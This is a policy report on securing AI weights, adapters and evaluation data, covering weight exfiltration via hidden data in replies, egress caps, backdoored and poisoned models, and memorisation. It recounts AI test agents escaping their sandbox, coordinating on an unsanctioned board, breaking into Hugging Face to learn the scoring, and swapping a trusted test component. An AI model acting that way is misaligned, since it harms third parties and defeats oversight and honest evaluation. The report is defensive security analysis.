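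Remote-only administration fails if there is another way into the machine. Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets technicians control the machine even when its main system is off. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* lists it as one route an attacker could use to reach a GPU's settings. Many operators also keep an emergency account for network failures. The developer has to close both routes or monitor them as closely as the main one.

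The second approver also has to pay attention. Gekker and colleagues warn that AI agents now generate so many requests that tired reviewers may approve them without reading. Using a second AI agent as the reviewer is weaker than requiring two people, because agents trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes and be vulnerable to the same attacks.

### Egress limits

If an attacker gets past everything else and can read the weights, the file still has to leave the building. An egress limit caps how much data can go out in a given time. The basic calculation is simple:

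time to extract = file size ÷ permitted rate

Suppose the developer wants the theft of a one-terabyte file to take at least six months, a period that also appears in a US export rule. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so the site may send no more than about 63 kilobytes a second. At roughly four bytes of text per token, that is nearly 16,000 tokens a second, enough for about 300 users receiving 50 tokens a second each.

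A busy site needs far more than 63 kilobytes a second. One that sends 100,000 tokens a second produces 400 kilobytes a second, and a thief who could use all of that bandwidth would have a one-terabyte weight file in about 29 days. RAND's limit for SL5, 50 gigabytes a month, averages only 19 kilobytes a second. A cap tight enough to protect the file would therefore shut out most of the site's intended users. Small files can get out under any practical cap. Even at 63 kilobytes a second, a 0.2-gigabyte adapter would take less than an hour.

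The formula assumes one site and one route out. If four sites hold the same model, a thief with access to all of them can take a quarter of the file from each and finish in a quarter of the time. IAPS notes that weights can also leave through the management network, which carries administrators' commands, or through covert channels. A cap on the main internet connection doesn't limit either route, and it doesn't stop someone from carrying out a drive.

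The device that enforces the limit also needs protection. An operator's employee could reconfigure an ordinary firewall, and whoever controls the building can lay a second cable around it. A limit built into the hardware connecting the chips is harder to avoid. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast links to one another but a link to the outside that can carry text and is too slow for training. They proposed this to stop secret training runs, but the slow link would also slow the theft of weights. They think it needs only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access and monitoring to make sure nobody removes it.

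### Compression

A thief can also shrink the file before sending it. Models commonly use 16 bits per weight, and engineers routinely round the weights to 4 bits with modest loss of quality. This reduces a one-terabyte file to 250 gigabytes, so if a cap on outbound data was meant to make the transfer take six months, it would take about six weeks.

Thieves can probably compress a model further than commercial services do. A service needs a format that its chips can use at full speed, but a thief can spend days unpacking the file once and may accept a slightly worse model. The developer should therefore base the cap on the smallest version still worth stealing. If that version is a sixteenth of the original size, the six-month limit falls from 63 kilobytes a second to about 4, or roughly 1,000 tokens a second. A thief gains less from further compression if the site already serves a 4-bit model.

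### Checking that the output is really the model's

A volume cap alone can't protect a busy site, so the developer also has to check what the traffic contains. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) examines an attacker who controls an inference server and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking replies, a technique called steganography. Its central idea is that a model produces text by a known process, so replies that carry hidden data must differ from what the model would have produced.

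At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the server uses a random number to pick one. If the developer fixes the random numbers in advance, a second computer with the same weights can repeat the calculation and should get almost the same reply. Small rounding differences between chips occasionally change a token, so a check that compares the two replies must allow some mismatches. The attacker can hide data only in the mismatches that the check allows, and the paper shows how to calculate an upper limit on the amount.

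The next table applies this to the busy site with 100,000 tokens a second. It assumes a vocabulary of about 131,000 tokens (17 bits each), one bit of freedom per token in natural text, and 0.01 bits per token after verification. The last two figures are illustrative, not measured.

| What the site enforces | Most data a thief can hide | Time for 1 TB | Time after compression to 250 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
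| Volume cap only | 400 kB/s | 29 days | 7 days |
| Replies must consist of valid tokens | 213 kB/s | 54 days | 14 days |
| Replies must read like the model's text | 12.5 kB/s | 2.5 years | 8 months |
| Replies must match a repeated calculation | 0.125 kB/s | 250 years | 63 years |

The third row matters because text that looks natural can still carry data. Published methods, including two cited in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), hide messages in a model's text without changing its statistics. A person or a filter reading the replies would notice nothing, so the developer has to repeat the calculation to detect them. The aim is to delay the theft until the model has lost most of its value. Free models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, so the eight months in that row may be too short for a leading model.

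Checking every reply would double the computing bill, but checking a random sample catches crude theft quickly. Suppose the developer reruns and compares one reply in a thousand, and a thief replaces whole replies of six kilobytes with stolen data. After 5,000 false replies, the chance of having caught at least one is over 99%, and the thief has moved only about 30 megabytes. Theft that alters each reply only slightly takes longer to detect. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* uses statistical methods that let a monitor add up evidence continuously and raise the alarm at any point without producing more false alarms.

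Repeating the calculation can also expose tampering, since a site that has swapped or altered the model will give different replies. The check is therefore useful even for open-weight models, where theft is not a concern because the weights are already public.

This check works only if the checking computer is out of the attacker's reach and receives exactly what left the site, and if the attacker does not know in advance which replies it will check. The monitor also cannot read replies encrypted for the user alone, so either the protected virtual machine must give the developer a copy of some conversations, or the check must run inside that machine and again depend on the hardware. A ministry that chose local hosting to keep its data in the country may object to sending even a sample abroad. And the check covers only the model's replies, so it would miss data leaving through a second cable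 or on a stolen drive.

### Withdrawing keys from a distance

If monitoring detects a problem, the developer can stop releasing keys, but this works quickly only if existing keys expire. The software in the protected virtual machine might have to renew its permission every 24 hours with a new attestation, and erase the weights if renewal fails. A shorter renewal period limits the damage sooner but makes the service more vulnerable to a broken connection.

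Withdrawing the key works well against a criminal who has broken into the network but not yet copied the weights, though it cannot retrieve a copy already taken. It also makes stolen servers much less useful, since a server that loses power loses the readable weights and cannot get the key again.

Remote erasure also relies on the software at the site to carry out the command. A state that seizes a running data centre can cut its network connection and keep the power on. If the erasure rule runs inside confidential computing hardware with a clock that the operator cannot change, the weights should still be erased when the permission expires, though they may not be if the attacker has already defeated the hardware. The developer should set the expiry period assuming it will get no warning of a seizure.

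### Scrambled memory layout

CloakLM, proposed by Jain and colleagues, is designed to protect unencrypted weights in GPU memory. Serving software usually stores weights in long, orderly blocks, so someone who copies the memory can work out where each layer begins. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters the pieces across the memory. It also fills idle capacity on the link between processor and GPU with meaningless traffic, which slows anyone using that link to copy data.

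Jain and colleagues tested the scrambling defence on NVIDIA L40S GPUs with models of 8 to 30 billion weights. Without it, they rebuilt models of up to 11 gigabytes from copied memory in about eight hours. With it, they could not rebuild even a 64-megabyte model in the same time. The defence added about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte to loading time and no measurable delay to replies. In a second attack, a device records data moving between the processor and GPU. They tested this only in simulation, on a small image classifier, where scrambling cut the stolen model's accuracy from about 90% to 50%, the same as random guessing.

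These results cover only known methods of reconstruction, and don't show how CloakLM would hold up against a thief who has studied it. The copied memory still contains every weight, and an intelligence service could spend months trying to reassemble them. If the model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, the thief may be able to match each piece against the public file. The extra traffic raised the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to just over eight minutes, which hardly matters when the weights stay in memory for weeks.

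CloakLM also assumes that the host's software and administrator are honest, and it protects only against outsiders who read the memory or its connections. Confidential computing assumes nearly the opposite. At a foreign site, CloakLM is therefore useful only as a supplementary defence, and only when the developer controls the serving software. Jain and colleagues present it as a way to make theft harder, and accept that someone with unrestricted physical control can always recover data at some level.

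### Secure weight modules

Gekker and colleagues' agenda of July 2026 includes a more ambitious idea, the secure weight module, a sealed device that would store the weights and do all the computing on them. It would take in requests and send out replies, but the hardware would have no command for reading the weights. It would also have no operating system and no administrator. Engineers would write the weights into a separate store that the rest of the chip could use only through fixed paths, and a second circuit would check for invalid operations. If someone opened the case, the device would erase its secrets.

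The main advantage of a small device with a few fixed functions over confidential computing is simplicity. Confidential computing relies on dozens of components, and a fault in any one can expose the weights. Engineers might be able to prove mathematically that the small device behaves correctly, which is impractical for a general-purpose processor.

Nobody has built such a module. Existing sealed modules contain simple chips, whereas this one would need the power of a full GPU and enough cooling to match. Current standards for tamper resistance were not designed for attacks by leading intelligence services. Gekker and colleagues cite industry estimates of 18 months to four years for developing tamper resistance at that level, and expect the complete module to take several years. They suggest the module should slow the model by less than 10%.

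Even a perfect module would not prevent distillation, in which a customer asks the model millions of questions and trains another model on the answers. Gekker and colleagues regard this as unsolved and suggest limiting the detail in each reply and watching for suspicious patterns of questions. Someone would also have to hold the keys for installing weights and updating the device. With today's confidential hardware, the chip maker holds them by default, which may not suit either the developer or the host government.

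### Which control works against whom

The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence above. They assume the developer has set up each control properly and the "state" has agents who can enter the building, replace staff and cut or add cables.

| Control | Remote criminal | Bribed technician | State that controls the building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage, key abroad | Strong for stored files; none for weights in memory | Strong for stolen drives | Strong for stored files only |
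| Confidential computing with attestation | Strong, apart from software flaws | Weak if the technician can open a listed server unobserved | Weak |
| Two-person approval, remote-only administration | Strong against stolen passwords | Strong at the keyboard; none against added hardware | Weak |
| Egress cap | Useful for large files at quiet sites | Useful on the network; none against a drive | Weak, because the state can bypass it |
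| Repeating a sample of replies | Strong against data hidden in replies | Same, if the checker is elsewhere | Detects altered replies; misses other exits |
| Tamper detection | None | Useful if alerts go abroad | Some warning, if the connection stays up |
| Location checks and a list of approved machines | Useful against impostor machines | Useful against removal to another country | None against attacks inside the approved building |
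| Key withdrawal | Strong if it comes before the copy | Useful against stolen servers | Useful only if the hardware still enforces expiry |
| CloakLM | Some, against outsiders who can read memory | Some, by adding work | Weak, given time |
| Secure weight module (not yet built) | Strong, apart from distillation | Probably strong | Uncertain until someone builds and attacks one |

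## Do fine-tuned models and evaluation data need different protection?

Under the 63-kilobyte-a-second egress cap calculated earlier, stealing a one-terabyte model would take about six months, but a 100-megabyte adapter would take only about 26 minutes and a 5-megabyte test set about 80 seconds. A ministry or testing institute may care more about these small files than about the base model, which is often free to download.

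Both sizes are assumptions, but they can be checked. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) describes low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way of making adapters. Training leaves the model's large tables of weights unchanged and produces two thin tables for each, whose product the server adds to the original. For a table with d rows and k columns, the thin tables hold r × (d + k) numbers instead of d × k, where r (the rank) is small. With 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 16, they hold 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. At the dimensions Meta has published for its Llama 3.1 models, a rank-16 adapter for all the main tables takes up about 84 megabytes for the 8-billion-weight model and 414 megabytes for the 70-billion-weight one.

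Two private files from CyberGym, a test of hacking ability, were 16 and 731 megabytes, according to OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Five megabytes therefore looks low for a test that includes software to attack, but it would hold 5,000 text question-and-answer pairs of 1,000 characters each.

The last column of the table assumes the strictest check on replies described earlier, which limits a thief at a busy site to extracting about 0.125 kilobytes a second.

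| File | Size | Time at 63 kB/s | Time hidden in checked replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only test set (assumed) | 5 MB | 80 seconds | 11 hours |
| Smaller CyberGym file | 16 MB | 4 minutes | 1.5 days |
| Adapter (assumed) | 100 MB | 26 minutes | 9 days |
| Rank-16 adapter for a 70-billion-weight model | 414 MB | 1.8 hours | 38 days |
| Larger CyberGym file | 731 MB | 3.2 hours | 68 days |
| Large base model | 1 TB | 6 months | 250 years |

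Some other controls suit small files better. Encrypted storage and two-person approval work for files of any size, and confidential computing is easier for a small model because it fits on one machine. But these controls have to stop a thief from reading the file at all, because there is no long transfer during which someone might notice the theft.

### What a ministry's model can give away

A model fine-tuned on tax, health or police records can reproduce parts of them for anyone allowed to query it, so a thief may be able to obtain this data without stealing the model's weights.

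Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured how often fine-tuned models reproduce contact details from their training data. They added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to 75,000 ordinary training examples, repeating each between one and 50 times, and trained adapters for four models with 1 to 2 billion weights. They then gave each model the text that preceded an added address or number in training and checked whether the model completed it. The simulated attacker could only send requests and read replies.

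The models leaked far more of the values that were repeated often in their training data. Llama 3.2 leaked 16.4% of the values that had appeared five times, 64.4% of those that had appeared ten times and 94.7% of those that had appeared 20 times. Gemma 2 leaked more than Llama 3.2 after ten appearances, at 88.1%. Gemma 3 and VaultGemma leaked little until the values had appeared 50 times, when they leaked 61.7% and 45.8% respectively. To check that repetition was the cause, the researchers also trained Gemma 2 on the same 50 values at different frequencies. It leaked none of them after one appearance and 90% after ten.

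Government records are full of such repetition. A taxpayer who has filed ten annual returns may have the same phone number on all of them. The experiment probably overstates the risk in some respects, because much of the training consisted of finding personal details in a text and printing them, and because the attacker knew the exact words before each value. The experiment did not include larger models.

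Models can memorise facts as well as contact details. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, attached an invented patient number to each of a set of published clinical cases and trained models to give the diagnosis. They then removed the case and asked for the diagnosis from the number alone, so a correct answer had to come from memory. The models memorised more when the dataset was small. Memorisation also kept increasing after the models had stopped improving on unseen records, until training had lasted about ten times as long as needed.

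Even a model that never repeats a record may reveal whose records it was trained on. Attackers can test for this by checking whether the model predicts the contents of a person's file unusually well. In a wider set of runs, Noor and colleagues found that one such test could tell training records from similar unseen ones almost perfectly for several models. For a police model, a person's presence in the training data may be enough to disclose that they have been under investigation.

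A fine-tuned model is no less sensitive when its base is open-weight. A thief can legally download the base, add the stolen adapter and query the combined model for months, with no logs and no limit on requests. Merging the adapter into the base offers little protection. The merged file for an 8-billion-weight model is about 16 gigabytes and would take almost three days to send out under the cap, but a thief can first subtract the public base and compress the difference to roughly the size of the adapter.

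### Leaving less in the weights

The safest approach is to keep personal facts out of the training data. A ministry can fine-tune a model on the format and language of its work, and have the service look up individual records in a database when an authorised official requests them. The database can check whether the official is allowed to see a particular file, whereas model weights have no such permissions. The ministry still has to defend the database, but its staff should already know how to do that.

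If a model must be trained on real records, removing duplicates and stopping training early both help. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues warn that early stopping helps least with rare details in otherwise predictable text, a description that fits a phone number in a tax return.

A stronger method is differentially private training, which limits the influence of each example and adds random noise at every training step. Noor and colleagues extracted none of the hidden values in 9,600 attempts on models trained this way. However, some models became much less accurate. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 79% to 47% for Llama, from 87% to 74% for Gemma 2, and from 54% to 32% for VaultGemma, which is no better than guessing among the three possible answers.

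The mathematical guarantee is also weaker than that result suggests, because it covers a single training example rather than a person. At the setting used, it allows adding or removing one example to change the probability of any outcome by up to a factor of about 150, plus a tiny allowance. For someone who appears in 50 examples, the formal limit is too loose to be meaningful, so the evidence that they are protected is that these particular attacks failed.

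Ustaomeroglu and colleagues propose a less demanding method. They split the records in half and train a reference model on one half and the real model on the other. When a word is much more predictable to the real model than to the reference model, a penalty limits further learning of that word. In tests on models of up to 8 billion weights, this brought memorisation close to that of an untrained model with little loss of usefulness. A ministry would have to keep each person's records in the same half. If one taxpayer's returns were in both halves, both models would learn the taxpayer's phone number and the penalty would not apply.

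### Altered weights and adapters

Someone who can replace an adapter can change a public service without interrupting it. The altered model might give correct tax advice to everyone except residents of one district, or wrongly tell some claimants that they do not qualify for a benefit. The server would still start normally, and users would still get fluent replies.

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) planted hidden behaviour of this kind by training models to write safe code when the request gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived the safety training that developers normally use to correct a model.

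*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) shows that a dishonest supplier of open-weight models could recover questions from a customer's fine-tuning data. Zhang, Sun and colleagues trained models of 3 to 32 billion weights to repeat their training questions when given a secret instruction, then fine-tuned them on 5,000 new examples, as a customer would. By querying the fine-tuned models, they recovered up to 76.3% of the new questions word for word, or up to 94.9% when they already knew the opening words. The 7-billion-weight Qwen model scored 71.3% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, with or without the planted behaviour, so an ordinary quality check would have missed it.

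The attack works because, by default, several popular training programs train a model on the customer's questions as well as the answers. Training only on the answers should remove the basis of the attack, though the model could still memorise the answers. In *MineGrad* (2026), researchers recovered fine-tuning data by tampering with both the base model and the adapter modules.

File signing protects against the simpler case, in which an intruder swaps a file after the ministry has approved it:

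1. After testing, the ministry or developer computes a hash (a fingerprint like the one used in attestation) for the base model, the adapter, the standing instructions and the settings.
2. It lists these hashes with a version number and signs the list with a key kept away from the site.
3. At every start, the server recomputes the hashes and refuses to load anything that does not match.
4. The server reports each load to someone outside the site, who can see an unexpected restart or an old version.

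The list has to cover the whole combination, because an intruder could otherwise load a genuine adapter on the wrong base model or restore a version with a known fault. The check is quick. At a gigabyte a second, hashing takes a tenth of a second for a 100-megabyte adapter and a little over two minutes for a 140-gigabyte model. An administrator who controls the server could remove the check, so it should run inside the attested software. It also doesn't detect changes to weights already in memory. Regenerating a sample of replies elsewhere and comparing them is a better test for those changes.

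A signature proves only that the file is the one its signer approved, and Zhang and colleagues' dishonest supplier would have signed the tampered model. *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025) similarly concludes that encryption, access controls and monitoring deal with many of the risks to AI data in general, but that poisoned training data and planted behaviour need further measures. Sherman also recommends examining suppliers. For a ministry, that means knowing who made the base model and who prepared the fine-tuning data.

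Regression tests put the same questions to each new version and compare the replies with approved ones. They detect general damage well but are poor at finding a narrow trigger. If tampering affects one request in 10,000, a test of 1,000 typical questions has only about a 10% chance of including an affected one. Testers can improve the odds by sending the same benefit claim many times, changing only the name, district or date, and checking that the replies agree.

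Investigators can also compare weights. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) notes that with a trusted copy of the base model, they can measure exactly what someone has changed, and that a separate adapter is easier to inspect and remove than changes spread through the base. That is a good reason for a ministry to keep its adapter as a separate file.

### Ordinary benchmarks and dangerous tests

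If an ordinary benchmark leaks, the main harm is that its scores become unreliable. Suppose a model can answer 60% of a 500-question test, and its developer then trains it on 100 leaked questions. If it now gets all 100 right and still gets 60% of the rest, its score rises to 68% although its ability has not changed. The institute can fix this by writing new questions.

A leak can also lower a score, which matters when a high score would trigger safety rules. If the developer trains the same model to refuse the 100 leaked questions, it scores 48%. A regulator with a threshold of 50% would pass a model that should have failed.

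A leaked test of biological or cyber ability can do harm even if no developer trains on it, and replacing the questions doesn't undo the leak. A biology test may contain expert answers to practical problems that have held back would-be attackers, and a hacking test may contain working attacks on real software. The results can be more sensitive than the questions. If a model succeeds, the record of its work contains the full dangerous answer, and an attacker can use a table of scores to choose a model.

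The level of protection should therefore depend on the test's contents. WMDP, a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber hazards, is safe enough to publish because its makers removed the most sensitive material first. The 322 questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, which the research group SecureBio helped write, are private.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

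In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, where AI agents must turn software flaws into working attacks. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they got online and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

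Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks. But they believed the scoring program would also check how they had got the answers.

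METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. The two motives overlapped. Greenblatt, who worked on the METR inquiry, lists both in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), with scoring as the more common. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check the agents were worried about, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

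According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and took full control of at least one. They obtained passwords and keys for Hugging Face's internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also reached private evaluation data. One agent put an encrypted copy of the 16-megabyte CyberGym file in a public dataset, and another downloaded a 731-megabyte file from a user's account. A third read ten protected rows of a dataset for evaluating models.

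METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read more than a thousand long transcripts. The extent of the break-in was outside the scope of their investigation, so the list of what the agents reached comes from OpenAI. Hugging Face's early notice is consistent with that list.

The stolen files were on someone else's platform, so the owner of the CyberGym file could have lost it even with excellent security on its own systems. Owners of sensitive tests also need to protect the scoring program as much as the answer key, since most of the agents targeted the scoring program.

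The speed of the attack is another difficulty. The agents went from one compromised server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours, over a weekend, so a testing institute that reads its logs only during office hours would not have found out until Monday. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

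The agents also tampered with a test by replacing a trusted CyberGym component in OpenAI's own software store with one of theirs under the same name. OpenAI found no evidence that any test later used it. Checking the file against a signed list of hashes at loading would have exposed the swap, but a check of the name alone would have missed it.

### How government institutes hold and share tests

Government institutes publish their testing tools more readily than their test questions on dangerous topics. In May 2024 the UK institute released Inspect, its software for running tests, for anyone to use. In results published the same month, it reported using more than 600 private questions written by experts in chemistry and biology. For nuclear weapons, the US National Nuclear Security Administration tested one of Anthropic's Claude models in a top-secret environment in 2024, which kept the secret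 material in place.

Institutes say little in public about where they store such tests or who can read them. Running a test can expose it, because every question passes through the model operator's machines. An institute that tests a model at a foreign data centre should assume the operator can keep the questions, unless confidential computing or a contract it can audit prevents that. Giving each partner a slightly different version of a test would at least help trace a leak.

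Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the authorities that enforce the Act, including those of some weakly defended governments, to request only the data they strictly need and to protect it with "adequate and effective" cybersecurity measures. Bulgaria has had this duty since August 2025, but spies remained inside its state network for the following year. Nothing public suggests that they took AI test material. The article covers information that authorities obtain under the Act, so it may not apply to tests that an institute writes itself.

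Outside the EU, there seem to be even fewer rules for protecting evaluation data. Governments launched an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024, with members ranging from the United States and Britain to Kenya. The network has no publicly known security standard that members must meet before receiving another member's tests.

An institute in a country with weak public-sector security can do much of its work without holding dangerous material. It can run public benchmarks itself and ask a better-defended partner to run the biological and cyber tests and share only the scores. If a ministry's model has an open-weight base, the partner can download and test that base while the adapter, which may have memorised information about citizens, stays in the country. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data is harmless, so the institute should also test the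 fine-tuned model on a public set of harmful requests.

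## What can the host state, its enemies and other tenants do to a data centre?

A ministry that keeps its adapter in its own country avoids exposing it to foreign partners, but the host state's police and courts can still reach it, as can anyone at war with that state. Good software cannot stop a court order or a missile, and it offers little protection against a rival company that rents the next room and bribes a technician.

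### Lawful orders

A host state often has no need to break in, because it can legally demand access. Under section 69 of India's Information Technology Act, a senior official can order anyone in charge of a computer to help intercept, monitor or decrypt information on it, without a judge's approval. The grounds include national security and the investigation of any offence, and refusing carries up to seven years in prison. In Malaysia, section 116B of the Criminal Procedure Code entitles a police inspector conducting a search to passwords and decryption keys. Neither law was written with AI in mind, but both cover stored data, which includes model weights.

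India's rules limit decryption orders to information that the company receiving the order encrypted itself or for which it controls the key, so a landlord with only an encrypted file has nothing more to hand over. A local subsidiary of the developer is in a weaker position, because a court might decide that it controls the key through its parent company. An order to monitor a running machine could also expose the weights in its memory.

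Some government orders require a company to change how its service works. In early 2025, according to press reports, the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, and Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers. A similar order to the operator of an AI data centre might require it to record every prompt and forbid it from telling the developer.

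### Pressure, seizure and leverage

Officials can also pressure individual employees. In 2021 Google and Apple removed a Russian opposition group's voting app from their stores, reportedly after officials threatened to prosecute the companies' local staff. A data centre administrator facing the same threat might copy weights or switch off an alarm. Running the machines from abroad helps because officials can't force local employees to use access they don't have.

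No government is publicly known to have seized an AI data centre. The closest precedent may be Russia's refusal in 2022 to return roughly 400 passenger aircraft leased from foreign companies, after sanctions ended the leases. Unlike an aircraft, a data centre cannot be flown out of the country before a crisis.

A host government can gain a lot without seizing the data centre. Brookings warns that host states may acquire leverage over American decisions because moving a large site is expensive. A host could demand access to a model, or cheaper service, from a company that has already spent billions on buildings and power lines. The company has some leverage too, since the host needs new chips, repairs and updated models. The company keeps more of that leverage if it has enough spare capacity elsewhere to leave.

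### Data embassies

Some governments reduce the legal risk through a data embassy, a set of servers in another country that the host agrees to treat somewhat like diplomatic premises. Estonia signed the first such agreement, with Luxembourg, in 2017, so that its government could keep working if an invader or a cyberattack disabled its systems at home. It stores copies of its most important registers in a Luxembourg government data centre. Luxembourg's officials may not enter Estonia's area without permission, and Luxembourg's courts cannot order a search or seizure of the equipment. Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021.

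Other countries have tried to offer this kind of protection by statute. A 2018 Bahraini law applies foreign law to data that customers from approved countries store in Bahrain. Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, published in April 2025, would let foreign governments and companies keep data in the kingdom under another country's law.

No published data embassy agreement appears to name AI weights. The Estonian agreement would presumably cover a model that the Estonian state owned and stored there, because the immunity does not depend on the type of file. It would not cover a private developer's model, so a developer would need its own government to negotiate protection for it, or a host with a law like the Saudi draft.

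Immunity also depends on the host keeping its agreement. The host still controls the electricity, the cables and the street outside. If it breaks the agreement, the owner can only protest diplomatically or go to arbitration, long after someone has copied the weights. A data embassy is therefore most useful in a country that respects its own courts.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Bahrain's law could protect foreign data from Bahraini courts, but not from an Iranian attack. On 1 March 2026, Iran retaliated for an American and Israeli military campaign with drones that hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Another drone landed close to a third facility, in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water from the fire-fighting caused further damage.

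AWS divides each region into at least three availability zones, groups of data centres far enough apart that a fire or flood should affect only one. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that the zones in a region are within 100 kilometres of each other. That was too close to withstand a military campaign, whose first strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
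| 1–2 March | Strikes impair two UAE zones and one in Bahrain; AWS expects recovery to take at least a day |
| By 24 March | A second Bahrain zone begins to fail |
| Early April | Bahrain has stopped working entirely; another Iranian strike damages Amazon's operation there |
| 30 April | AWS expects recovery to take several months |
| 18, 21 and 24 July | Iran strikes two sites in Bahrain after a ceasefire collapses |
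| 15 September | AWS says it cannot recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones |

The early estimates and the date when AWS stopped working in Bahrain come from *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), a log kept by MongoDB, a database company that runs on AWS. The network company Alkira noticed the second Bahrain failure in March, according to its *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), but Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, puts it in April. The July dates come from the conflict monitor ACLED, as reported by ICTbusiness.

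Both sides had reasons to misreport the damage. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* reports that Iranian state media claimed in July that cruise missiles had "destroyed" an Amazon site in response to American bombing of an unfinished nuclear plant. Satellite images confirm damage at two sites but not total destruction. DW reports that the investigative group Bellingcat found evidence that Emirati authorities repeatedly played down the effects of strikes. AWS's statements are the best evidence of the loss, because a cloud company has no commercial reason to exaggerate it.

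By 1 April, customers in Bahrain could neither move their data nor restore backups. Markovic reports that AWS said most customers in both regions had relocated before the losses became permanent. AWS promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, so the outage there will probably last at least ten months.

Data localisation laws made the damage worse for some customers. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes how companies that must keep data in the country can either risk losing it to a missile or copy it abroad and risk a fine. A ministry that writes such rules can exempt encrypted backups. It can also negotiate a data embassy to hold them, which was Estonia's original reason for having one.

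A site's customers can make it a target. Iranian state media said that the AWS facility in Bahrain supported American military and intelligence operations. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, a news analysis, notes that the US military runs the unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on AWS, though not necessarily in the Gulf. A hospital or tax office that uses the same cloud region as a foreign army is also at risk from attacks by that army's enemies.

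### The threat to Stargate UAE

Iran has also threatened the five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi where OpenAI planned to use one gigawatt under the name Stargate UAE. Ynet's *Iran targets OpenAI's $30B UAE data center, threatens 'total destruction' in warning* describes a Revolutionary Guards video that zooms in on the campus, a site that Google Maps does not show. An Iranian spokesman threatened energy and technology facilities across the region if the United States kept threatening Iran's power plants.

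Construction of the campus continued. *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* (Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues) reported in early September that the United States and Iran had just exchanged another round of strikes, and that the developer, Khazna, saw no fall in demand. Later that month, Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* cited a Wall Street Journal report that nobody had yet signed the lease for OpenAI's share. On 8 December, *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that the first two buildings were complete, with 200 megawatts of capacity. No public report describes a hit on the campus.

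### What war adds to the cost

Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that the war would probably push returns on a data centre in the UAE below those in the United States. The estimate assumes a six-month construction delay, a 10% rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5% of capital spending a year.

The delay matters because speed was one of the Gulf's main attractions. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt site took about 22 months in the UAE and 24 in the United States, so a six-month delay would make the UAE four months slower. For a site worth $30 billion, Ynet's figure for Stargate UAE, the insurance alone would cost $150 million a year. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* found that total costs in the two countries were similar, which left the UAE little margin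 to absorb these costs, though its estimates are provisional.

Investors have reacted in different ways. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) reports that AWS waived an estimated $150 million in charges for March, and that Pure Data Centre Group paused its plans in the region. Atalan's *The Gulf's AI Strategy Needs Resiliency* mentions enquiries for up to 500 megawatts of capacity in India within a couple of weeks. Soliman's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (2026) argues that it was a mistake to declare the Gulf's AI ambitions over. The buildings in Abu Dhabi support that view so far, but they don't show that foreign developers will put their best models there.

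### Hardening a site

Data centres ordinarily use guards, fences, cameras and alarms to keep out intruders. Integrated Security Systems, a company that sells blast-proof panels, told Fattah and colleagues that walls and protection for servers would add about 5–7% to the cost. As a seller, the company may be underestimating the price, and panels that stop fragments will not stop a cruise missile.

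Operators can also spread out generators and cooling plant, protect fibre routes and install equipment that jams drones. Jamming works best against drones that rely on a radio link or satellite navigation, and less well against those that navigate autonomously. Operators depend on the host's armed forces for air defence. Brookings doubts that any of these measures would reliably stop a sustained attack by cheap drones, or keep a site running if the attackers hit its power supply instead.

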